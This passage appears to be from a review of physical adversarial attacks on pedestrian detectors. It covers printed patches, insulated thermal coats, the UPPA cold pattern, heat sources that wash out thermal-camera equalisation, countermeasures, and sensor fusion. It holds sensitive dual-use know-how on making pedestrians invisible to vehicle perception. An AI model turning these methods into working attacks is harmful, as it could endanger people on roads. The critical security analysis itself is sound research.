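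Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, disagree with Cao and colleagues about misplaced boxes. They sort failures into omission (no box), substitution (a box around the patch) and displacement (a box that fits neither the patch nor the person). They consider omission the least dangerous because a system can register that the detector returned nothing, whereas a misplaced box looks like a correct detection.

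That argument holds if the system has already detected the person. On an ordinary street, an empty list is also the correct output when nobody is present, so a missed pedestrian raises no warning unless the tracker or another sensor has already found them. A box around the patch on someone's chest at least puts an obstacle in the right direction. Displacement covers errors too different to judge together, since it includes both the head-and-shoulders box in the example and a box on the far side of the road.

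### Separating the pattern from the paper

Any patch covers part of the body, and that alone makes some detections fail. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the random patch had a PASR of 16% to 23%, depending on the detector. They measure PASR against the detector's own output on the unaltered image, so it is zero without a patch, and the random patch's entire rate comes from covering people with something meaningless.

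To avoid crediting the attack with failures it did not cause, Liang and colleagues first paste a grey square the size of the patch onto each person, then test the attack only on images where the model still detects the person. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) instead subtracts the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it. Both corrections improve on a raw success rate, though subtraction can understate an attack. If a detector already fails in 60% of cases without the patch, the attack can add at most 40 percentage points.

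### Why patches weaken on other detectors

The optimisation tunes the pattern to lower one network's scores. Other networks trained on similar photographs have usually learned some, but not all, of the same features, so part of the effect carries over. AdvReal's pattern, computed on YOLOv2, succeeded in 89.39% of digital tests on that detector, 77.92% on YOLOv3, 59.09% on Deformable DETR and 51.08% on Faster R-CNN. Deformable DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of an image to the others. The 70.13% on YOLOv12 and the 19.70% for the 2022 texture also come from these digital tests, although the paper's abstract presents both as physical results.

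*AdvReal* attributes the lower rates to architecture. Faster R-CNN's first stage may filter out misleading regions, and a small patch may have less influence on a transformer because it processes the whole image. These explanations are plausible but untested. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of roadside cameras, found that transfer also depends on direction. Patches computed on YOLO detectors succeeded against Deformable DETR in 16–62% of cases, while patches computed on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO detectors in about 74%. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that using a different type of detector from the attacker's gives much protection.

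Attack success also drops on road images. Attackers mostly compute patches on photographs about 600 pixels wide in which people are large, while images from driving datasets are 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide and most pedestrians in them are small. If a detector shrinks an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, a pedestrian 180 pixels tall becomes 60 pixels tall, and a patch a third of that height has only 20 pixels of height for its pattern.

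### The P3A study

Cao and colleagues designed their attack, P3A, for both problems. Their attacker has one detector and one set of ordinary photographs, the Inria pedestrians. During optimisation, P3A adds empty margins to some photographs so that people take up less of the image, as they do on the road. It also multiplies each candidate box's score by the box's overlap with the largest person in the image, and minimises the highest product. Lowering the scores alone tends to leave boxes with moderate scores and poor overlap, which reduces mAP but not the number of visible people. Lowering the overlap alone failed to hide anyone, even in a single image.

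They tested the patches digitally on 11 detectors and nine datasets, seven of them from driving. Those seven come from only four separate sources, because one is a subset of another, one derives from another, and one consists of the frames just before those in another.

The paper's introduction gives a PASR of "up to" 52% on unseen detectors and 54% on unseen datasets, but these figures are averages. Among the eight older detectors, individual pairs range from 31.20%, for a patch computed on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv4, to 85.67%, for one computed on SSD and tested on a small version of YOLOv3. T-SEA averages about 46% on the driving datasets, so the improvement is moderate. The random patch averages about 20%, so the computed pattern adds about 30 points.

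The choice of measure also changes which attack looks stronger. When patches computed on YOLOv2 were used against Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowered mAP to 53.39%, while the 2019 T-shirt pattern lowered it only to 62.86%. But the T-shirt pattern had the higher PASR, at 44.91% compared with 26.03% for T-SEA, which barely exceeded the random patch's 23.07%. P3A lowered mAP much further, to 27.00%, but its PASR of 47.46% was only slightly higher than the T-shirt pattern's.

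### Computing one patch on several detectors

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tried another way to make patches transfer between detectors. Their attack, AdvAD, optimises one patch against both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each along the way so that neither dominates. The resulting patch should rely less on the peculiarities of either detector.

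SSD is the only detector tested that the program had not used. On MS-COCO photographs, AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP to 32.08%, compared with 37.47% for the 2019 patch and 52.07% for a plain white patch. On YOLOv5 with a second dataset, the 2019 patch did slightly better than AdvAD, lowering mAP to 18.55% compared with 19.15%, although the paper says that AdvAD consistently outperforms earlier attacks.

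These figures cannot be compared with AdvReal's or P3A's because Zhu and colleagues average over all object classes, including cars and chairs as well as people, and use an IoU threshold of 0.45. For their physical tests, they give example pictures but no success rates. The study supports the modest claim that computing a patch on two detectors helps against a third, but it does not estimate how often a detector would miss a pedestrian.

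### Newer detector designs

P3A's patches are somewhat less effective against recent detectors. Their average PASR is about 43% on the transformer RT-DETRv2, 38% on YOLOv8 and 47% on YOLO11. Older adversarial garments are much less effective. Liang and colleagues' test set included 41 photographs of people in adversarial shirts made for earlier detectors, and each of the 11 models they tested detected the wearer in at least 39.

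They then computed a new patch for each model, using full knowledge of its internals. Besides ordinary detectors, they tested small vision-language models, which respond to a written request such as "locate the person" with box coordinates. They computed the patches on everyday photographs and also tested them on 999 street images from Waymo's cars. The table shows eight of the 11 models, with success counted only where the model had found the person behind the grey square.

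| Model | Type | Success on everyday photographs | Success on Waymo images | Of which no box at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | detector | 78.3% | 86.1% | 81.5 points |
| YOLO26s | detector | 65.3% | 38.7% | 31.0 points |
| RT-DETRv2 | transformer detector | 61.9% | 80.4% | 61.2 points |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | detector with text prompt | 63.6% | 62.1% | 8.8 points |
| YOLO-World | detector with text prompt | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.4 points |
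| InternVL3-2B | vision-language model | 57.7% | 35.4% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language model | 20.1% | 39.7% | 0.0 points |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language model | 9.2% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |

A newer detector design does not by itself protect against an attacker who has the model. Some attacks worked better on street images than on everyday photographs and others worked worse, so results on everyday photographs poorly predict how an attack will perform on the road.

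The low attack success rates of some vision-language models can be misleading. A model that writes coordinates as ordinary text produces a box whether or not it detects the person, so an attack cannot easily suppress the box. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate on everyday photographs rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. Some of these models also perform poorly without an attack. InternVL3-2B, for example, detected only 27.6% of the unaltered Waymo pedestrians. Rewording the prompt also raised MiniCPM-V's failure rate from 9.2% to 42.7% with the same patch.

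*A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two main detector designs on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of real printed patches. Neither design had a clear advantage. The transformer RT-DETR had a slightly higher mAP than the CNN YOLO11 (0.17 against 0.15) and continued to recognise more objects, but it also misclassified 406 objects, compared with 123 for YOLO11.

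### Distance, angle, light and motion

Physical tests take a lot of work, and nobody can hold the conditions constant. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues blame this for inconsistent evaluations. *AdvReal* reports one of the larger sets of measurements, made by running YOLOv5 on photographs of people in printed clothes at three distances, in good and poor light. None of the patterns in this selection was computed on YOLOv5, so they all had to transfer to it.

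| Pattern | Good light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-board patch (2019) | 81% | 35% | 27% | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| T-shirt pattern (2019) | 81% | 73% | 8% | 100% | 28% | 14% |
| All-round texture (2022) | 97% | 82% | 21% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 84% | 94% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| AdvReal, computed on YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 34% |

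The three oldest patterns lose most of their effect within two metres. T-SEA and AdvReal hold up better, and *AdvReal* concludes that distance and light hardly affect its pattern. One of its results contradicts this: the version computed on YOLOv2 fell from 97% to 34% at four metres when the light was poor. Each percentage is based on about 37 pictures, so a single picture changes it by nearly three points. The comparison also lacks a test with ordinary clothes, so some of the success in poor light may be due to the detector's difficulty in the dark. Four metres is still very close for a car, though Yan and colleagues measured their TriPatch only up to 1.5 metres.

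For angle, the *AdvReal* team filmed wearers turning through a full circle, and success again fell when they stood side-on.

Digital tests can give very inaccurate success rates for patches seen at an angle. Yuan and Zhang fixed printed patches to signs, books and other rigid objects, photographed them from many positions, and compared the results with those from the common shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into a picture. When the camera was less than one metre away and more than 45 degrees off the frontal view, the real patches succeeded in 0.19% of cases and the pasted ones in 59.85%. The averages over all positions were similar, at 45.26% for real patches and 51.72% for pasted ones, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. These tests used an image classifier and no people, so the percentages do not apply to pedestrian detection, but many pedestrian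 studies use the same shortcut.

There is little evidence on how motion affects these attacks. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of detecting vehicles from above, patches on moving toy cars lowered an undefended detector's confidence to 0.11, although motion blur might be expected to erase a patch's pattern.

Cao and colleagues ran a small road test of pedestrian detection. One person with a printed patch on their chest stood still, facing a car that approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. The researchers filmed the approach with a phone in the car and ran the detectors on the video, so no detector controlled the brakes. With P3A's patch, a small version of YOLOv4 missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.30 seconds, during roughly the last four metres. The longest run of misses was 0.40 seconds with the 2019 patch and 0.30 seconds with T-SEA's.

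At 7 km/h the approach takes about ten seconds, so the detector must have found the person at least occasionally before the final gap. The researchers focused on close range because they consider misses at longer distances unlikely to be dangerous. That may be true at walking pace. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road, excluding reaction time, and covers the last four metres in 0.3 seconds. Whether it hits the pedestrian therefore depends mostly on detection at longer distances.

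## How heat can hide a pedestrian from a thermal camera

Printed colours barely show up in a thermal image, so the shirts and patches described so far should have little effect on a thermal camera. An attacker has to change the heat that the camera detects instead, and researchers have found two ways to do that. A person can wear something that alters the pattern of warmth on their body, which hides only the wearer. Or someone can add heat elsewhere in the scene, which disrupts the camera's processing and can hide a stranger in ordinary clothes.

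### Why thermal attacks use large, smooth shapes

Warm objects give off more infrared radiation than cool ones. The total power per unit of area is

M = ε σ T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily a surface radiates. A face at 33°C radiates about 19% more than a wall at 20°C with the same emissivity. A surface with low emissivity radiates less, so it can look colder than it is. The camera's sensor is a grid of bolometers, tiny elements that warm up slightly when radiation reaches them. The camera converts this warming into a greyscale image, in which warmer areas are usually brighter.

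This process preserves fine patterns poorly. Most of the studies below use FLIR ADAS, a public collection of thermal road images. Its camera has 640 pixels across a 45-degree field of view, so one pixel covers about 1.3 centimetres of the scene at 10 metres and about 4 centimetres at 30 metres. A pedestrian 1.75 metres tall is about 135 pixels high at 10 metres and 45 at 30 metres. Heat also spreads sideways through cloth, which softens the edges between warm and cool areas. The image has a single channel, so an attacker cannot use colour. The attacker can therefore use only the position and outline of fairly large warm and cool areas.

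### From bulbs to an insulated coat

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, were the first to hide people from a thermal detector with a physical object. They began by applying the 2019 method for printed patches to greyscale thermal images. The resulting pattern lowered average precision by 74.57% in digital tests, but it was mostly pixel noise, which a printer cannot reproduce as heat.

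They then worked in the opposite direction. They measured how a small bulb appears to a thermal camera and let the program build a pattern only from such spots. A bulb produces a soft, round glow that closely follows a Gaussian curve:

g(x, y) = s · exp( −[ (x − a)² + (y − b)² ] / 2w² )

Here (a, b) is the centre of the spot, s is its brightness above the background, and w is its width. The bulb fixes s and w, so the program could only move the centres. It had nearly 1,000 times fewer numbers to adjust than with the pixel pattern, and the attack was weaker, with a drop of 64.12% in the digital test.

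On video, at distances of 3 to 15 metres, a real board of lit bulbs, which the person had to hold while walking around, lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 34.48%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%, so the bulbs themselves account for about 20 points.

Later attacks mostly block body heat or cool the clothing. In 2022 members of the same group made a suit covered in insulating squares arranged like a QR code. It worked from several angles, but it looked odd, and seven people needed 15 days to make it. The group also found that clothing insulated all over had only a weak effect, probably because a uniformly cool body still has the outline of a person.

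Later attacks hid the materials inside clothes, where bystanders cannot see them. In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used hot and cold patches and treated the detector as a black box. Their program tried many arrangements, kept those with the lowest detection scores, and recombined them. They report success rates above 80% at most of the distances and angles they tested. Others have since made clothing that targets visible and thermal cameras at the same time.

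The best-controlled test of a thermal garment comes from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a 3D model of a person in a coat and covered it with real thermal photographs, taken by day and by night, indoors and outdoors. They then used a program to choose where to put insulating patches inside the coat. Each patch keeps body heat from reaching the fabric over it, so the fabric there looks dark to a thermal camera but normal to the eye.

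Volunteers stood 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera and turned on the spot. They wore the computed coat, a coat with the same number of patches in random places, or an ordinary coat. The table shows how often YOLOv9 missed the volunteers in 6,000 images.

| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random patches | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Computed patches | 80.11% | 76.85% |

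Zhu and colleagues counted a person as missed unless a box scored at least 0.7, which is stricter than the common threshold of 0.5 and favours the attack. But they applied the same threshold to the ordinary coat, so it cannot explain the difference between the coats. The comparison with random patches shows that the arrangement accounts for over 50 points.

The coat's success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres. Crossing the arms covered much of the pattern and lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. Above about 30°C, the patches come close to body temperature and the pattern fades. A pattern computed on YOLOv9 alone transferred poorly to other detectors. In physical tests, YOLOv8 missed the wearer in 50.11% of cases and DINO, a transformer, in 18.55%. Computing the pattern on three detectors together raised these rates to 68.33% and 57.29%.

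A fixed pattern cannot adjust when the weather or background changes. *AdvDyn* (2026) therefore proposes a patch with adjustable emissivity, which could change how warm it looks to suit the scene. This would remove one limit on wearable attacks but make the clothing more complicated.

### UPPA, one cold pattern for every wearer

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out to compute a single cold pattern that works on anyone, using a method they call Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA). They present it as the first universal attack of its kind because they consider earlier thermal patterns specific to one person, pose or scene. That description doesn't fit the 2021 bulb board, whose designers had already averaged over all the pedestrians in their training images. UPPA adds a better match between the shapes the program can draw and the shapes heat can form.

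The pattern consists of cold blocks with curved edges. Each edge is a Bézier curve, which runs between two fixed corners, P₀ and P₂, and bends towards a third point, P₁:

B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2t(1 − t) P₁ + t² P₂, for t from 0 to 1

The program can move P₁ inwards or outwards, within a limit that keeps neighbouring blocks from colliding, and it can switch whole blocks on or off. It searches these designs with particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate in a group moves step by step, partly towards its own best earlier version and partly towards the best version in the whole group. The program rates a design by the detector's average confidence score over all the training images, with simulated creases, shifts and noise. It needs only the scores, so the search is black-box.

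In digital tests on the FLIR images, the success rate was 62.42% against YOLOv3, 89.91% against Faster R-CNN and 20.20% against the transformer DETR. Trying random designs and keeping the best, instead of using the search method, still reached 55.41% against YOLOv3. Blocks that looked hot instead of cold reached 51.59%. Both results suggest that breaking up the body's heat pattern matters more than the exact design. Curved edges do help, since blocks with straight edges reached 52.23%, about 10 points less than the curved ones.

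In the physical test, a person wore cold patches outdoors, 4.8 to 8.4 metres from the camera. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every image up to 6 metres and in 85.29% of images at 8.4 metres. Hu and colleagues give an overall success rate of 92.59%, although the rates they list for each distance average about 95%.

The 92.59% physical success rate needs some care because it comes from 232 images and a single detector from 2018. It is also well above the pattern's 62.42% digital success rate on the same detector, although physical results are normally worse. This is probably because the physical test was easier for the attack, with a large, close figure and little variety of people and places. The test also did not include a garment with randomly placed patches, so it is unknown how much the arrangement of the patches contributed to the result. Retraining YOLOv3 on attacked images cut the pattern's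 digital success rate on another dataset from 86.21% to 28.16%, whereas similar training cut the insulated coat's rate only from 86.38% to 75.10%.

Both of the 2026 garments work best within about 8 metres. A car at normal speed has to detect the wearer from further away than that, a limitation printed patches share, but 8 metres may be enough to fool a surveillance camera at a gate.

### How a hot object hides someone else

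The camera works properly with all of these garments and produces an accurate image of an unusually dressed person. In *The Heat is On*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues looked for weaknesses inside the camera instead. They divide its work into three stages. In acquisition, a lens focuses radiation onto the sensor. In calibration, the camera corrects for drift in the sensor's pixels. In equalisation, it adjusts the contrast before the image goes to the detector. They found a weakness in each stage, and the one in equalisation makes real pedestrians disappear.

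A thermal camera typically records 14 or 16 bits for each pixel, which gives thousands of possible values. The detectors in these tests take 8-bit images, which have only 256 grey levels, so the camera has to decide how to share those levels out. The simplest way is linear scaling:

I_eq = α · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) · 255

I is a pixel's raw value, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest raw values in the image, and α is a constant for the camera. Since I_max is in the denominator, one very hot object affects the brightness of everything else.

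An invented image of 1,000 pixels shows how much, with α set to 1. Without the hot object, its 20 pixels show road.

| Part of the image | Pixels | Raw value | Grey level without the hot object | Grey level with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 200 | 6,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 500 | 7,000 | 128 | 13 |
| Trees | 200 | 7,100 | 159 | 16 |
| Pedestrian | 80 | 7,400 | 255 | 26 |
| Hot object | 20 | 14,600 | not present | 255 |

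The pedestrian is as warm as before, but the contrast with the road has fallen from 127 grey levels to 13. Contrast within the figure also falls. If the face and the coat differ by 60 raw units, they are 19 grey levels apart in the normal image and only 2 apart in the other. The detector receives a dark, nearly featureless image with one bright spot.

Most advanced thermal cameras use non-linear equalisation to avoid this problem. Ordinary histogram equalisation assigns grey levels by the number of pixels instead of by temperature, so a pixel's grey level is 255 times the share of pixels that are no warmer than it is. In the example, the road would be at 179 and the pedestrian at 250, however hot the hot object was. Plateau equalisation, a common refinement, also caps the count for each raw value so that a large, uniform area such as a road does not use up too many levels. With a cap of 100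 pixels, the contrast between pedestrian and road would be 115 levels.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that cameras with plateau equalisation can still behave as if they used linear scaling. They attribute this to scenes where temperatures vary so much that no count reaches the cap, so the camera has nothing to clip and redistribute. At one plausible setting, 19% of the FLIR road images met this condition, as did 35% and 61% of the images in two other collections.

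This explanation does not fit the textbook algorithm, which becomes ordinary histogram equalisation if no count reaches the cap. Histogram equalisation is not linear and would still leave a contrast of 71 levels in the example. The cameras may redistribute pixels in some way that their makers have not published. However, the measurements do not depend on the explanation. In images from a real camera, a hot object lowered a pedestrian's brightness by up to 91%, and the linear formula fitted the results. The loss was the same wherever the pedestrian stood, as expected if one scale applies to the whole image.

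### Missed pedestrians in simulation and on the road

To measure the effect on detectors, the researchers added recorded heat sources to the FLIR images and applied linear scaling. Mean average precision for pedestrians fell to below 0.1 for all three detectors, from 0.35 for YOLOv5, 0.30 for YOLOv8 and 0.73 for Faster R-CNN. Bhupathiraju and colleagues summarise the loss as 50%, but these figures imply a relative loss of at least two-thirds for each detector. The researchers applied linear scaling to every image, although their survey suggests that it would occur naturally in only some. The result therefore describes a camera already in the vulnerable state, not an average over ordinary driving.

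Two other equalisation methods also failed in simulation. The detectors missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians with a method that adjusts contrast region by region, and 72% to 87% with one that splits the histogram at its mean. Cars were easier to find in both cases, perhaps because they are larger and the detectors were already better at finding them.

The team also tested two fusion models, which combine an ordinary image with a thermal one. They left the ordinary image unchanged, but average precision for pedestrians still fell by a reported 45%. One model lost 0.80 and the other 0.31, from starting scores of at least 0.94. For cars, the losses were only 0.10 and 0.18. A plausible reason for the pedestrian losses is that the models had learned to rely on the thermal image to detect people, who usually stand out in it.

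The researchers used three cameras outdoors: a FLIR Boson, an InfiRay T2S and an FPV XK-C130. At night, without added heat, all three detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With added heat, the detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from the Boson and the T2S, both at night and in daylight.

The researchers then mounted the cameras on a car and drove towards a stationary pedestrian at 40 km/h. The table gives the range across the three detectors and the lowest rate of false obstacles in a separate drive at the same speed.

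| Camera | Pedestrian missed | False obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

The 100% rate is more worrying than the digital results because it would leave a tracker with no earlier detection to continue from. The XK-C130 did better, probably because its maker uses a different, unpublished equalisation method. For the pedestrian tests at night, the researchers set the Boson's plateau limit by hand to make the camera respond linearly, simulating a scene with widely varying temperatures. Those tests show what happens once the Boson is in that state, but not how often it would reach it on the road.

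The weather was also warm, at 26–28°C during the night tests and 31–33°C during the day. The researchers put the apparent temperature of people at 30–36°C, so their pedestrians were only slightly warmer than the surroundings. On a cold night, a pedestrian would contrast more with the surroundings, and some of that contrast might remain after the scaling.

### False obstacles from calibration and the lens

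The false obstacles in the table come from calibration. Each pixel's reading drifts as a thermal camera warms up, so the camera estimates the error, called an offset, and subtracts it. Some cameras measure the offset by briefly closing a shutter. Cameras for driving usually avoid that interruption by estimating the offset from a running average of the scene. This method assumes that the scene changes constantly, so anything that stays the same must be drift.

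A hot object that stays in one part of the image violates this assumption. The camera treats some of the object's heat as error and raises the offset there. If the object then disappears, the camera keeps subtracting too much. A patch of road with a raw value of 7,000 and an excess offset of 300 will appear as 6,700, a cold mark that lasts until the next correction. If the mark is shaped roughly like a person, the detector may report a pedestrian. The researchers observed such marks for minutes after the heat source had gone. Exhaust pipes and direct sunlight can also cause them, though without an attacker they would rarely look like a person.

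The weakness in acquisition is a reflection inside the lens. Ordinary cameras also produce such reflections, but these have the shape of the aperture, usually a polygon. In a thermal camera, the reflection keeps the shape of the heat source and appears on the opposite side of the image centre. In stationary tests, Faster R-CNN detected a person-shaped reflection as a pedestrian every time. When a small robot drove towards the source at 2.5 km/h, the detection rate was 76% for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8. The effect requires very short range and careful alignment, so it threatens a moving car much less than the equalisation weakness does.

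These false obstacles do not hide anyone, but they could make a car brake unnecessarily. They could also lead engineers to make the system less sensitive to thermal detections, and so more likely to miss real pedestrians.

### Countermeasures inside the camera

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a separate fix for each stage. For equalisation, their program looks for abrupt, isolated spikes at the hot end of the histogram and ignores those pixels when it sets the scale. In the invented image, ignoring the 20 hot pixels would return the pedestrian to 255, against a road at 128. They report that this fix reduces the loss of mean average precision from 50% to 4%.

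The outdoor test of this fix was fairly small, using Faster R-CNN and a stationary pedestrian beside a heat source, with 100 frames at each of four distances. The detector found the pedestrian in 96.3% of frames at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and all frames at 10 and 5 metres. The researchers also ran the program on 565 road images with harmless heat sources such as sunlight. Its output closely matched that of normal equalisation, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical. This second test matters as much as the first because a fix that removes hot objects could easily have damaged ordinary images.

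For calibration, the program counts how long each pixel's offset has been rising without a break. If the rise lasts too long, it stops updating that pixel until the offset begins to fall. It should still correct real drift, which does not usually rise so steadily. The program might mistake a person standing still for a heat source, but in a five-minute test with a pedestrian in view, small body movements kept resetting the count, and updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total. Faster R-CNN continued to detect the pedestrian with 92% confidence.

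To remove reflections, the program finds very hot areas and darkens the pixels at the mirrored position, where a reflection would appear. This removed every false pedestrian in the team's tests. People are not hot enough to trigger it, but if a real pedestrian stood at the mirrored position of a hot exhaust, the program might darken the pedestrian. The reported tests do not cover that case.

All three fixes were tested against the attacks they were designed to stop, but none was tested against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and computes a way around it. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of heat-related attacks on vehicles, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) add that heat patterns that look physically plausible can still get past such checks. The fixes also do nothing against the insulated coat or UPPA, because the unusual pattern really is on the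 person and a camera with perfect equalisation would only show it more clearly.

### What the tests leave open about production vehicles

In the published experiments on thermal attacks, researchers recorded images and ran public detectors on them afterwards. They did not test a car's own perception software or whether a vehicle would brake, and their setup had no lidar, radar or tracker. Aaryan and Zhou rate thermal attacks as highly practical for night driving, but they based that rating on their own judgement of these experiments and did not test any thermal cameras.

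Whether the equalisation attack would work on a production car depends largely on whether its detector receives raw values or 8-bit images. The attack works because the camera reduces thousands of raw values to 256 grey levels. In the invented image, the pedestrian and the road still differ by 400 raw units, whether or not the hot object is there. A detector trained on raw values might therefore still find the pedestrian, provided that the hot object did not overwhelm the sensor. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested only detectors that use 8-bit images. The robotaxi companies have not disclosed which kind of input their detectors use or what their equalisation settings are.

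The researchers told the makers of the three cameras about their findings and had not heard back when they finished the paper. Sara Rampazzi, who led the group, said in the University of Florida's news release about the study, *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat*, that she did not expect to hear from the companies, which tend to be secretive about their technology. A manufacturer may therefore have fixed the problem, or may never have had it, without outsiders knowing.

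Aaryan and Zhou recommend testing how the planner, not just the detector, responds to unusual heat. They also want these tests to count the real hazards that a defended system misses when its other sensors are unreliable. A car that ignores suspicious thermal images could do well on tests with false obstacles and still hit a pedestrian at night.

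## Whether combining sensors prevents the miss

A printed shirt does not change the body shape that lidar measures or the movement that radar detects. Those sensors should therefore still detect the pedestrian when the attack makes the camera's detector miss them, which is the main security argument for giving a car several kinds of sensor.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, spell out the assumption behind this argument. If an attack leaves at least one sensor untouched, there is always some way of combining the data that gives the right answer. But a particular car may not use that method, and an attacker may find a way to affect all the sensors at once.

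### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the program combines the finished lists of objects. It has to work out whether a lidar box B_L and a camera box B_C belong to the same person. As Khan, Islam and Hasan describe it, the program projects the three-dimensional lidar box onto the camera image and checks the overlap:

IoU( Proj(B_L), B_C ) > τ

Here τ is a limit the engineers choose. In early fusion, the program first merges the raw or nearly raw data, for example by matching lidar points to camera pixels, and then one detector works on the result. This takes more computation and requires precise calibration of the sensors' positions. In mid fusion, a separate network extracts features from each sensor's data, and a shared network combines them.

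Late fusion can use handwritten rules, which engineers can inspect and extend with safety measures. A network that learns to combine the sensors may be more accurate, but its behaviour when the sensors disagree is harder to predict, because they mostly agree in ordinary training data.

### How the rule changes the miss rate

Suppose an adversarial shirt makes the camera's detector miss the wearer in 90% of frames, while the lidar's detector misses 2%, and the two fail independently. If either sensor may raise the alarm, the system misses the pedestrian only when both sensors do:

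0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, or 1.8%

If both must agree, the system finds the pedestrian only when both sensors do, so it misses

1 − (0.10 × 0.98) = 0.902, or 90.2%

With the second rule, adding a nearly perfect lidar makes the system slightly worse than the camera alone. Engineers may still want the sensors to agree because this prevents false alarms. The table extends the example by assuming that the camera misses 5% of pedestrians when not under attack and that each sensor raises a false alarm in 1% of frames.

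| | Camera alone | Either may raise the alarm | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, with the shirt | 90% | 1.8% | 90.2% |
| Pedestrians missed, no attack | 5% | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Frames with a false alarm | 1% | 1.99% | 0.01% |

At ten frames a second, the first rule would produce a false alarm about every five seconds and the second about every 17 minutes. Real systems filter detections over time, so a car would not brake that often, but false alarms still give designers a reason to require that the sensors agree.

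In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) tested a fusion model from Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. The model confirmed an obstacle only if the camera and lidar detections overlapped by at least half.

### When the sensors fail together

The calculation above assumed that the camera and lidar fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance that both miss is

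P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

In ordinary driving, assuming that the sensors fail independently can greatly understate how often both miss a pedestrian. If the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 2%, multiplying the rates gives 0.1%. But if the camera also misses everyone the lidar misses, perhaps because they are far away or half hidden, the true rate is 2%, which is twenty times higher.

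With the shirt, this kind of overlap hardly matters. A system that accepts a detection from either sensor can't miss more pedestrians than its lidar does, so its miss rate could rise from 1.8% to 2% at most. To raise it further, the attacker has to make the lidar miss more often. If one object made the lidar miss 80% of the cases that the camera missed, the system would miss 72% of all cases.

Researchers have looked for such common causes in two pairs of sensors: ordinary and thermal cameras, and cameras and lidar.

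### Clothing for ordinary and thermal cameras

In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a shirt and trousers designed to evade detectors that use both visible and thermal cameras. Some areas carry a printed pattern and others hide body heat. The researchers kept these areas separate because the heat-blocking film on an earlier garment had covered the print and dimmed its colours. Their program computed the colours and the layout of the areas together, using a 3D figure with both a visible and a thermal surface, seen from all sides.

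In digital tests, with a pattern computed for each detector, the clothing succeeded in 99.6% of cases on average. In the physical test, five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, between morning and nightfall, 2 to 15 metres from a pair of cameras. The table shows how often each detector missed the volunteers in 5,220 pairs of images. The hand-held patch is an earlier design that also targets both cameras.

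| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Hand-held patch | Computed clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so the computed arrangement accounts for 52 to 64 percentage points of the miss rate. Among the fused detectors, early fusion had the lowest miss rate and late fusion the highest, but the two differ by less than six points, and five volunteers are too few to rank the detectors with confidence.

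The two separate detectors resisted the attack best, and running them side by side could do better. If a detection by either one is enough, the system misses the wearer only when both fail. Based on their individual miss rates, that could happen in between 26% and 61% of cases, or in 39% if the failures were independent. The true figure is probably above 39%, because the wearer's distance and pose affect both images. If both detectors had to detect the wearer, independent failures would cause a miss in 86% of cases.

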